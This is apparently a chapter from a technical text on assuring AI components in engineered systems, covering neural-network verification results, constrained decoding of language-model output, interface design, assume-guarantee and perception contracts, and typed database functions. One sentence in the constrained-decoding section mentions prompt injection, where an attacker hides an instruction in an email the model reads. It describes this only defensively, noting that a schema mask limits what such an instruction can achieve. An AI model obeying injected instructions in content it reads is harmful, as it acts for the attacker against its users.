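| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
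| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it. In some of those questions, only one pixel can change, which keeps the set of inputs small. Transformers also contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and the people who set the transformer questions removed any that a basic relaxation could prove. They kept the transformers to two or three layers because larger ones would have been too difficult to verify.

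Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but the question-setters had removed most instances with counterexamples, so a faulty tool that claimed to prove everything could get a perfect score. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

Most of the image questions are about *robustness*, meaning that the network's label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to a small amount. Robustness remains unproven for many images, even with networks trained to make it easier to prove. One classifier in the 2026 competition labels 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct for 66.0% of the images when each pixel may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A robustness proof alone doesn't show that a label is correct, because a network can label a stop sign as a speed limit sign under every permitted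 change.

Verifiers can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, in second place, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A false proof is more serious than a missing counterexample because it could let a dangerous network into service. The organisers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

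### Where a proof stops applying

A proof covers only the stated property and the chosen box of inputs. If the box assumes that an intruder flies no faster than 1,000 feet per second, the proof doesn't cover one that flies at 1,100. The system has to check at run time that each input lies inside the box. This check can't catch a faulty sensor if the wrong distance it reports is still inside the box. The ACAS Xu proofs also consider one advisory at a time. To show that a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart, engineers need a model of how both aircraft move.

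Retraining voids the proof, because changing the weights creates a different network. In the small example, suppose further training raises the weight on the first node from 1 to 1.1. The output becomes 1.1 × ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), which reaches 1.1 at x = 1 and y = 0, so the proof that it never exceeds 1 no longer applies. A clamp on the output would still enforce its limit. For the hybrid aircraft system, each new version of the network would need another two days or more of solving, and the list of failed boxes would change.

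Many verification methods also treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round. If two ACAS Xu advisories have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one is lowest. Reluplex itself rounds, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrects the error when it exceeds 10^−6. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not guarantee soundness".

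Rounding has also caused trouble in judging the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every proposed counterexample on a fixed version of the same software. The input had to lie exactly within the box. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 10^−4, the tool that proposed the counterexample still earned its points, but the organisers did not penalise other tools for having proved the property.

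Some verifiers account for rounding in their calculations. PyRAT, the third-placed tool, does so on ordinary processors, according to its developers, and its results there remain sound. If a verifier ignores rounding, an engineer can leave a margin, for example by proving that a generator's output stays below 69.9 MW when the real cap is 70 MW. The margin has to be larger than the rounding error on the hardware that will run the network, which may differ from the hardware that ran the proof.

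## Constraining what a language model can write

Clamping and projection suit a network that outputs a fixed set of numbers. A language model writes text of varying length, one token at a time, and a single misplaced quotation mark can make the whole text useless to the program that reads it. *Constrained decoding* bounds the text as the model writes it by blocking every next token that would break a given set of rules.

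The rules usually come from a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values of a structured output. Suppose a language model writes entries for a calendar program. The schema might require a field called "minutes" that holds a whole number of at least 1. In JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, {"minutes": 30} satisfies this schema. The reply "Sure, I've booked half an hour" doesn't, and neither does {"minutes": "30"}, because the quotation marks turn the number into text.

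### How constrained decoding works

1. Before the model starts, a program translates the schema into a state machine or a grammar. A *state machine* lists the stages the text can be at and the characters that may come next at each stage. After {"minutes": the number must start with a digit from 1 to 9. After that digit, the next character can be another digit or the closing bracket. Nested data, such as lists inside lists, needs a *grammar*, which also keeps track of the brackets that are still open.
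2. At each step, the program works out which tokens it can allow. A token can contain several characters, so the whole token has to fit the rules, and it must still be possible to complete the text afterwards.
3. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as it always does. The program then sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero, which is called *masking*.
4. The program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.
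5. It picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and returns to step 2. Writing ends when the object is complete.

The formula for steps 3 and 4 is

P_C(s_t) = P(s_t) · 1[s_t allowed] / Z_t.

P(s_t) is the model's own probability for the token s_t, given the prompt and the text so far. The term 1[s_t allowed] is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z_t is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. Suppose the model is about to write the number of minutes and gives "30" a probability of 0.60, "half" 0.25, "thirty" 0.10 and "45" 0.05. Only "30" and "45" are allowed, so Z_t is 0.65. The new probabilities are 0.60/0.65 ≈ 0.92 for "30" and 0.05/0.65 ≈ 0.08 for "45".

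Like a clamp, the mask works for any weights and any input. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email that the model reads may change the number of minutes, but can't make the model write anything outside the schema.

The extra computation can be small. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, timed two open-source tools on five small models. XGrammar, which uses a compiled grammar, translated each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed writing by less than 4%. Outlines, which builds a state machine, took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average to translate a schema, and 19.5 seconds in the worst case. It also slowed writing by 9–13% on four of the models.

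Engineers who run an open model can add a tool like this themselves, but those who use a hosted model depend on what the provider offers. A *JSON mode* requires valid JSON but no particular fields, while a *schema mode* also enforces the engineer's schema. With *function calling*, the model fills in the arguments of a named function, such as one that creates a calendar event.

### When a valid output still fails to arrive

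Masking keeps the text from breaking the rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will finish the text. Most systems limit the number of tokens in an answer. If the model reaches this limit in the middle of a long text field, the program receives the beginning of a valid object with no closing bracket. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, call a constraint reliable if the partial text can always be completed. Their definition, like most earlier work, ignores the length limit.

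Measurements show this gap. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, used XGrammar on 500 competition maths problems, and 90.8% to 98.0% of the outputs had the required form, depending on the model. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, got valid output 96.2% of the time with masked JSON and 81.4% with masked LaTeX, a format for typesetting documents. Truncation is the most likely cause of the invalid outputs, since a mask doesn't stop a model from adding more and more steps to a list.

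A hosted model may also refuse a request, and the provider then returns a refusal message instead of the object. Many tools support only part of the schema language. For example, a tool that doesn't support limits on list length may reject the whole schema if it contains one. Or it may silently ignore the limit, which is worse because the engineer would think the list is bounded when it isn't.

The program can also reach a point where no token is allowed. Z_t is then zero, so the formula would divide by zero. This can happen if an earlier check let through a token that made the text impossible to complete. The risk is greater with diffusion language models, which can fill in later words before earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loop in C, where the model has written "for (" and ")" with room for only one token in between, but a valid loop needs two semicolons there.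 An earlier method accepted the closing bracket because it assumed that any number of tokens could fit in a gap.

Zhang and colleagues instead fill the gaps with several of the model's own guesses, and accept a new token only if at least one of the resulting texts can still be completed. In a test on partial programs known to be completable, ten guesses were enough to find a workable filling for 98.1% of the programs with one model and 97.3% with another. In the remaining cases the method would reject a good token, which takes extra time but doesn't let an error through.

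### Valid text with the wrong content

Chavan tested the five models on 14 tasks, such as writing JSON objects, calling functions and extracting data from receipts. The content score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the values or function calls were correct.

| Model | Valid without masking | Valid with masking | Content score without masking | Content score with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
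| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With only 14 tasks, 78.6% means 11 valid outputs. Masking helped most when the model had the right value in the wrong form. On the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks or "$4.98". The mask forced them to write numbers, and their content scores on this task rose from 0 to 1.

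Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without masking. The output was valid because the schema required a list of at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring checked only whether each argument was present. A schema that required both calls would have forced Qwen3-0.6B to write a second one, but the email might have been just as meaningless.

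Commercial models can do this too. Lee and colleagues gave maths problems to gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, and used a grammar to force its answers into XML, another data format. Accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model often filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." An older model, gpt-5-nano, scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect the newer model's training for structured output focused on JSON.

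A wrong value can also look normal. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The masked model produced a valid calendar entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a length of 180 minutes. A calendar program would accept it. An upper limit of 120 minutes in the schema would have blocked this error, but not a wrong length of 60 minutes.

### How masking changes the odds

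Masking can make a valid but wrong answer much more likely than it was in the model's own distribution. Suppose only "10" and "25" are valid, and the model writes one digit at a time. The first digit is "1" with probability 0.9 and "2" with probability 0.1. After "1", the probability of "0" is only 0.01, while after "2", the probability of "5" is 0.9. Without masking, the model would write "10" with probability 0.009 and "25" with probability 0.09. Masking forces "0" after "1", which raises the probability of "10" to 0.9.

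Without masking, the model writes "10" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "25" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Everything else it writes is invalid. With masking, both first digits are allowed, so the model still starts with "1" 90% of the time. It then has to write "0", because the mask blocks everything else.

| Output | Probability without masking | Share of the model's own valid outputs | Probability with masking |
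|---|---|---|---|
| "10" | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| "25" | 9% | 91% | 10% |
| Anything invalid | 90.1% | – | 0% |

The mask allows "1" as the first digit even though the model will probably try to follow it with something invalid. The mask then blocks the invalid continuations, but by that point the model can't go back and choose "2". At temperature zero, the output would be "10" every time.

This seems to contradict a theorem by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*. They show that masking never lowers the probability of a correct answer Y* if the rules permit that answer, and if the prompt and any reasoning already written stay the same. The probability of the whole masked answer is

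P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T),

where T is the number of tokens and each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step. No Z can be larger than 1, so dividing by them can't make the probability smaller.

The example is consistent with the theorem. If "25" is correct, its probability rises by a ninth, from 0.09 to 0.09/(1 × 0.9) = 0.10. But the probability of "10", the other valid answer, rises a hundredfold, from 0.009 to 0.009/(1 × 0.01) = 0.90. Reddy and colleagues derive the same formula and focus on this uneven effect, which favours answers with steps where the allowed tokens had little probability.

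Masking could harm the rest of the system even though it slightly raises accuracy. Without it, about 90% of the outputs were visibly invalid, so the program could have discarded them and tried again. Retrying until it got a valid output would take about ten attempts on average and give "25" 91% of the time. With masking, the program gets a valid answer on the first attempt, but 90% of these answers are wrong.

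*Grammar-aligned decoding* is meant to sample with the probabilities in the table's third column without all the retries. Lee and colleagues note that sampling exactly from this distribution is intractable, so practical methods approximate it.

### Whether masking harms reasoning

Language models often solve problems better if they can write out their working first. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. It answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, when it could write only an answer field, but gave the correct answer, 14, when it wrote a free draft first. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of loss, because it assumes the reasoning stays fixed, and here the format changed how much reasoning the model could write.

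The dispute over how much structured output harms performance goes back to Tam and colleagues, who tested JSON, XML and YAML in 2024. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, summarises their result as a significant loss in reasoning, with larger losses under stricter constraints. Later experiments have tried to separate the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it with a mask, but their results differ on which matters more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, reports little loss from the request and a loss from the mask that varies greatly between models.

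| Source | Models | Accuracy lost by asking for the format | Further accuracy lost by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open models | 3.9 points on average | 1.6 points on average |
| Reddy and colleagues | Six open models | 0.2 to 5.2 points | 9.4 to 27.6 points |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Three open models | From a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4 | 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points |
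| Ray, calendar task | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Not measured | 43.5 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eleven open models | Not isolated | None; gains of up to 17.4% |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a correct answer. The table's figures for Reddy and colleagues count a right answer even if it isn't in the required format. They also report a strict score, which requires the answer to be both correct and valid. On this score, masking did better than asking for the format in 17 of 24 comparisons, worse in six and the same in one. On the maths problems, the two methods were never more than 3.4 points apart. This suggests that a program that needs JSON couldn't have used many of the correct answers that masking appeared to lose.

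But the scoring can't explain everything. Lee and colleagues also count correct answers in the wrong format, yet with JSON, masking lowered their six models' scores on the same set of maths problems by only about 4 points on average, compared with about 20 for Reddy and colleagues.

The choice of model probably explains some of the remaining difference. Reddy and colleagues used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models from 2024, while most of the models Lee and colleagues tested are newer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, masking lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and the older Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3, with the same task and schema. Newer models may have had more training in writing JSON, which would make the allowed tokens more probable and the mask less disruptive. gpt-5.4-nano's collapse on XML fits this explanation, even though that model is recent.

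A grammar also determines where the text ends. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that this confounds comparisons of masked and unmasked models, because an unmasked model may keep explaining its answer after the point where a masked one has to stop. The paper therefore tests the same prompt under three conditions: a free answer of up to 256 tokens, a free answer that stops after the first line, and a first line restricted to a fixed list. Comparing the last two separates the effect of the mask from that of the shorter text.

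#### The case that masking helps

Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the reported losses to unequal prompts and formats. They gave masked and unmasked models the same prompt and required the same format from both. In one test, the models had to join the last letters of several names. They first reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer from their reasoning. For the original task with four names, the mask on this second step required exactly four letters. Accuracy rose for all six models, by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

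Nguyen and colleagues distinguish *format constraints*, such as requiring JSON, from *validity constraints*, which use knowledge about the answer. Format constraints helped less, because models that already follow the format gain little from them. Validity constraints helped more consistently and produced the largest gain, 17.4%. However, they were tested mostly on the letter task, where the correct length is known in advance, and few real questions come with such a strong clue.

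They also tried forcing the reasoning to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally helped on maths problems, but it lowered one model's accuracy by 6.6% on problems from a 2026 competition. Their results agree with the other experiments that writing the reasoning inside JSON can hurt performance. On the letter task, four of the six models did better when they reasoned freely and a second step produced the answer.

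#### A result that the theorem doesn't explain

Ray's calendar experiment is harder to reconcile with the theorem. He gave a small model 200 requests for meetings. When the prompt asked for JSON, every output was valid and 91.5% were correct. When a mask enforced the same schema, every output was still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. In 102 of the 104 errors, only the meeting length was wrong.

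By the theorem, accuracy should have stayed at 91.5% or higher if the mask had permitted the same correct texts and nothing else had changed, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. The tool may have blocked correct texts that the schema accepts. JSON allows fields in any order and extra spaces between them, but a masking tool may fix the order and spacing, which changes what the model has already written when it reaches the length of the meeting. The software that runs the model can also affect accuracy. Ray found that the accuracy of another model, SmolLM2, changed when he switched between two such programs.

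In Ray's larger experiment, with three small models, masking raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, while the share that were both valid and correct fell slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%. This second average can mislead, because two Qwen models lost 6.1 and 12.6 points on this measure while SmolLM2 gained about 16. Monitoring only validity would have shown a large improvement, even though the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

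#### Schemas that ask for too much

A long schema can lower accuracy even without a mask. Fan gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of 100 difficult maths problems. It scored 88.7% when it could reason freely and 52.5% when the prompt asked for a long JSON object containing the known values, the approach and a check of each step. It scored 80.7% when the prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose. Much of the loss with JSON occurred because the model ran out of tokens before it finished. Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model with simpler schemas.

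Truncation isn't the only cause, because GPT-4o-mini still lost 28.0 points in Fan's experiment when it had four times as many tokens and none of its answers were truncated. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in both formats. Fan's explanation is that reasoning and formatting compete for a model's limited capacity, so a format lowers the score more when the problem is already close to the model's limit.

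The provider's options also made a large difference to GPT-4o-mini's results. It solved 60% of the problems in free text and 51% in JSON mode, a gap that could be due to chance. When it had to call a function, it solved 10%, because it wrote only the function's arguments and no working. When it could choose whether to call the function, it called it for only 8 of the 100 problems and solved 57% overall.

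#### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The experimental results are more consistent about the remedy than about the cause. Reddy and colleagues let the model write a free draft, then add the draft to the prompt and use constrained decoding for the final output. The draft makes the required tokens more probable, so the mask has less to change. Across six models and four sets of problems, the average strict score rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5%. For a one-billion-parameter model, the score on school maths problems rose from 15.2% to 39.0%.

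Lee and colleagues tested a similar method that uses two requests, one to get the answer and one to format it. Compared with a single request, this method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and reduced it in two. Letting the model write out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations but reduced it in 11.

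The second request takes extra time and tokens. Reddy and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter model took 1.78 minutes to work through the whole set of maths problems this way, compared with 1.57 minutes with ordinary masking. Even this small increase may not be worthwhile for short tasks that need no reasoning, such as copying a date from an email.

The second step can also introduce errors. In the four models whose answers Reddy and colleagues traced, between 72.9% and 83.6% of correct drafts led to a correct final output. The rest, roughly one in five, lost the right answer during formatting. Wrong drafts almost never led to correct outputs. If the program keeps the draft, a later check can compare it with the final output and flag any answer that changed.

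## Designing the interface between the AI module and the rest

The *interface* is the agreed description of what an AI component passes to downstream components and what each value means. A schema can guarantee that an output contains a number called "distance", but the interface also has to specify whether a value of 40 means metres or feet, whether it is measured from the camera or the front bumper, and whether it describes the distance now or half a second ago.

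### What an interface has to fix

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that an interface must define more than an output format, including units, coordinate systems, the period a value applies to, its uncertainty and source, and how the component reports something it can't identify. Without this information, downstream software can easily treat a guess as fact.

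Suppose a camera module looks for the nearest obstacle in a car's lane, and a cruise control uses the result to keep a safe gap. The module sends 20 messages a second. A full interface could look like this:

| Field | Permitted values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | 1 | The edition of the interface that the message follows |
| frame | A whole number that rises by one each time | The picture that the message describes |
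| captured_at | Milliseconds on the car's shared clock | When the camera took the picture |
| expires_at | captured_at + 200 | When the receiver must stop using the message |
| valid | true or false | False if the module's self-checks have found a fault |
| result | OBSTACLE, CLEAR or NO_ANSWER | NO_ANSWER means that the module works but can't tell, for example in thick fog |
| distance_m | 0.0 to 150.0, only with OBSTACLE | Metres from the front bumper to the nearest point of the obstacle |
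| error_m | 0.0 to 10.0, only with OBSTACLE | The true distance is within this many metres of distance_m in at least 99% of such messages |
| clear_to_m | 0.0 to 150.0, only with CLEAR | How many metres of empty lane the module could see |

The interface also has to define what the receiver does with every kind of message, including the ones that should never arrive:

| Message | What the cruise control does |
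|---|---|
| Valid, OBSTACLE | Plans for the shortest distance consistent with the message |
| Valid, CLEAR | Keeps to a speed from which the car can stop within clear_to_m |
| Valid, NO_ANSWER | Stops accelerating and relies on radar; hands control to the driver if this lasts more than a second |
| valid is false | Ignores all the other fields, switches to radar and warns the driver |
| No new message, or the same frame again | Uses the last message until it expires, then acts as for NO_ANSWER |
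| A value out of range, a missing field or an unknown version | Acts as if valid were false |

Suppose a message gives a distance of 40 metres with an error of up to 2 metres, and arrives 150 milliseconds after the camera took the picture. The car is travelling at 20 metres a second, so it has covered 3 metres since then. If the obstacle isn't moving towards the car, the shortest distance consistent with the message is 40 − 2 − 3 = 35 metres. If the module timestamped its messages when it sent them, instead of when the camera took the picture, the cruise control couldn't account for this delay and would plan for 38 metres.

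The separate result field replaces the common practice of using a special number, such as −1, to mean "no answer". A receiver that isn't programmed to handle this convention will calculate with the number. If the distance goes from 40 to −1 between two messages, the obstacle seems to approach at 820 metres a second, and the car brakes as hard as it can.

At 20 messages a second, a 99% bound in the error field allows the true distance to fall outside the stated range once every five seconds on average. The bound also covers only measurement noise, not missed detections. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model the two separately in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*. If the network overlooks a parked van, the cruise control receives a false CLEAR, which has no error figure.

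If the component that receives the AI module's output can only continue or stop, it will often stop unnecessarily. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that steers along a runway or taxiway using a neural network's estimate of where the centre line is. The system can respond with NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

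### Ariane 5

In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight after its main computer read a failure message as flight data. The rocket carried no AI, but the same mistake is possible at any interface. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the chain of events.

Two identical units, one active and one backup, measured Ariane 5's orientation and movement. Both ran a routine that aligned their sensors before launch. The routine served no purpose after lift-off, but it was set to keep running for about 40 seconds of flight because an older rocket, Ariane 4, had needed it to. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence,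 the value became too large for the integer.

The backup unit stopped first, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The specification required a unit that met any such error to indicate the failure on the data line, store the details and shut down its processor. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern of bits, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees out of line with its path, and the force of the air tore it apart.

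On Ariane 501, a validity flag that the main computer checked would have prevented the false correction. It would probably not have saved the flight, because by then both inertial reference units had shut down and the rocket had no guidance. The Inquiry Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available estimate. Following that advice makes a validity flag more important, because the receiver needs a way to distinguish a best-effort estimate from a reliable measurement.

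Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail this way, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The unit therefore depended on an assumption about the flight path that nobody had checked for the new rocket.

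### Contracts that state their assumptions

An *assume-guarantee contract* is a pair (A, G), where A is what a component may assume about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees as long as A holds. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) compares this to a datasheet, where the listed performance applies only under certain conditions, such as a temperature range.

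The camera module and the cruise control could have these contracts:

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera module | Visibility of at least 100 metres | An error of at most 5% of the true distance |
| Cruise control | A distance error of at most 3 metres, and a speed of at most 20 metres a second | A gap of at least 5 metres |

To find out what the two achieve together, an engineer *composes* the contracts. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, give the standard formula. If the camera's contract is (A, G) and the cruise control's is (A′, G′), the contract of the combined system has

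assumptions: (A ∩ A′) ∪ (A ∩ ¬G) ∪ (A′ ∩ ¬G′)

guarantees: (G ∪ ¬A) ∩ (G′ ∪ ¬A′)

The symbol ∩ means "and", ∪ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Under the guarantee formula, each component either meets its guarantee or has had its assumptions broken. In the assumption formula, A ∩ A′ covers the ordinary case, where both components get the conditions they need. The other two terms cover cases where a component gets the conditions it needs but still fails.

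The raw result is hard to use. It is long, and it mentions the camera's error, which nobody outside the system can observe. Pacti, the software tool that Incer and colleagues built, drops the two failure terms and rewrites the rest in terms of outside quantities. Here, the cruise control needs an error of at most 3 metres, and the camera's error is at most 5% of the distance d. The need is met whenever 0.05 × d ≤ 3, which means d ≤ 60. The combined contract is then:

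- **Assumes:** visibility of at least 100 metres, an obstacle no more than 60 metres away, and a speed of at most 20 metres a second.
- **Guarantees:** a gap of at least 5 metres.

Combining the two contracts reveals a limit that neither contains on its own. At 80 metres the camera may be wrong by 4 metres, so the combined contract no longer covers the car. The engineer can ask for a better camera or design a cruise control that tolerates larger errors at long range.

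Contracts also help locate a fault after an accident. In *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a contract fails only if its assumptions held and its guarantees did not. If the car hits something when visibility is 50 metres, the camera module has not broken its contract, and investigators should ask why the system was running in fog.

The guarantee in a learned component's contract still needs evidence. If the contract specifies "an error of at most 5%", some other part of the system has to check or enforce that bound, because stating it doesn't make a neural network more accurate.

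### How wrong an estimate may be

The cruise control doesn't need the same accuracy everywhere. An error of 4 metres matters little at 80 metres and could cause a crash at 10. A *perception contract* defines which estimates are acceptable for each true state of the system. In mathematical terms it is a function M that takes a true state x and gives a set of estimates M(x). For the camera, M(d) could be all values from 0.95d to 1.05d. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two properties:

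- **Conformance:** for every true state and every environment that the contract covers, the module's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the whole system stays safe even if the controller receives any estimate from M(x) at every step.

The two properties trade off against each other. Widening M makes conformance easier because it allows more estimates, but the controller then has to handle worse ones.

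Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each picture, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and direction. The approach starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres, and the aircraft must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The ambient light and the angle of the sun vary.

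One program fits a contract to sample data and computes every position the aircraft could reach if its estimates stayed within that contract. If any of these positions lie outside the corridor, the program divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions that cause large errors, and tries again. After 12 rounds, it found a contract that kept the aircraft in the corridor.

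Li and colleagues wanted at least 90% of estimates to conform. A sample can overstate the true share, so they allowed for a gap of ε = 0.01 and accepted a chance of δ = 0.001 that the gap was larger. The number of samples needed is

n = −ln(δ)/(2ε²) = 6.91/0.0002 ≈ 34,500.

They used 40,000, and 92.4% conformed. The aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining lighting conditions, but left it in eight of ten landings under the conditions that the program had removed. Some of the removed conditions were surprising, including a range of nearly normal brightness in which glare from the sun hid the points on the runway.

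These results don't prove that the aircraft lands safely, because the mathematical argument requires every estimate to conform and 7.6% of the samples did not. The 30 successful landings add some evidence of safety, but a system that failed one landing in ten would still complete 30 in a row about 4% of the time. Li and colleagues add that the conformance figure applies only while the aircraft meets the same mix of conditions as in the samples.

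Other researchers derive such bounds with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets an error limit from past errors. If 99 errors have been recorded, a new error that arises under the same conditions has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) calculates limits that vary with the system's state. In a standard test problem, where a car has to climb out of a valley, these limits led to a much smaller set of reachable positions than the time-varying limits of earlier methods.

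#### Using a perception contract while driving

A moving car has only an estimate of its distance from the vehicle ahead, so it can't look up which estimates the contract allows for the true distance. But it can use the contract in reverse to work out which true distances are consistent with the estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies this method to a simulated cruise control. A second neural network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and camera estimates, turns each estimate into a set of possible true states. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in the set, such as the one with the shortest gap.

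Miao and colleagues combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect information, the car completed all 54 safely. With the camera's raw estimates, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and increased the average driving time by 2.8%. They deliberately chose five kinds of extreme weather, so the 45 failures are not an estimate of how often such a car would crash.

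In the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the true state was sometimes missing from the set that the second network produced. This network is also a learned model, and its set included the true state 91.2% of the time on test data. Nine of the 12 failures involved one of the three controllers, and another controller had none, although all three used the same camera software and correction. An engineer who replaces a controller therefore has to recheck how much error the system can tolerate.

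### Typed functions in place of free-form queries

When the AI component is a language model, the interface also determines what its output can make other software do. Suppose an employee asks for all work requests that John Smith entered. In one design, the model writes a query in SQL, the usual language for databases, and the system runs whatever it writes. In another, the model gets a short list of *typed functions*, such as work_requests(author, from_date, to_date), each of which runs a fixed query. The model can only choose a function and fill in values of the right type.

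de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval*, compared the two designs at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company. Its nuclear plant databases have grown through decades of small changes, and the people who ask questions usually can't judge whether a query is correct. Both systems used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In the free-form system, the model looked up similar example queries, then adapted one or wrote a new one. Another step checked that the tables and fields in the query existed. In the function system, a main agent passed each question to a specialised agent, such as the one for work orders. This agent chose from functions containing SQL that experts had already reviewed, and a program checked every value the agent filled in. If a call failed, the agents could retry a limited number of times.

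A language model then scored the answers for relevance and faithfulness, where higher is better, and the two systems came out almost equal:

| Measure | Functions | Free-form SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the question | 4.55 | 4.50 |
| Relevance to the question and the retrieved data | 4.60 | 4.50 |
| Faithfulness to the retrieved data | 4.40 | 4.36 |

Human experts scored the answers from 0 to 5 against known correct ones and rated the function system clearly higher than the free-form system. The free-form system often gave completely wrong answers, while the function system was consistently right or partly right. The automatic scores didn't reflect this difference because they also reward an answer that accurately reports that the query found no data. An answer can also be faithful to the retrieved data even when the query retrieved the wrong data.

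Only the function system had specialised agents, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the fixed queries alone. But a model that writes its own SQL can join the wrong tables and return a plausible but wrong number, and a fixed query that has been reviewed rules out this kind of error.

Experts have to write and maintain a function for each kind of question, although de Costa and colleagues suggest letting a model draft the SQL for experts to review. Their system couldn't yet chain functions, so it couldn't find out how many bearings are in stock for a certain machine, which requires looking up the part number and then passing it to the stock function. Long lists of functions also make it harder for a model to choose the right one. De Costa and colleagues cite trials in which a model chose noticeably better after the number of tools was cut from 46 to 19.

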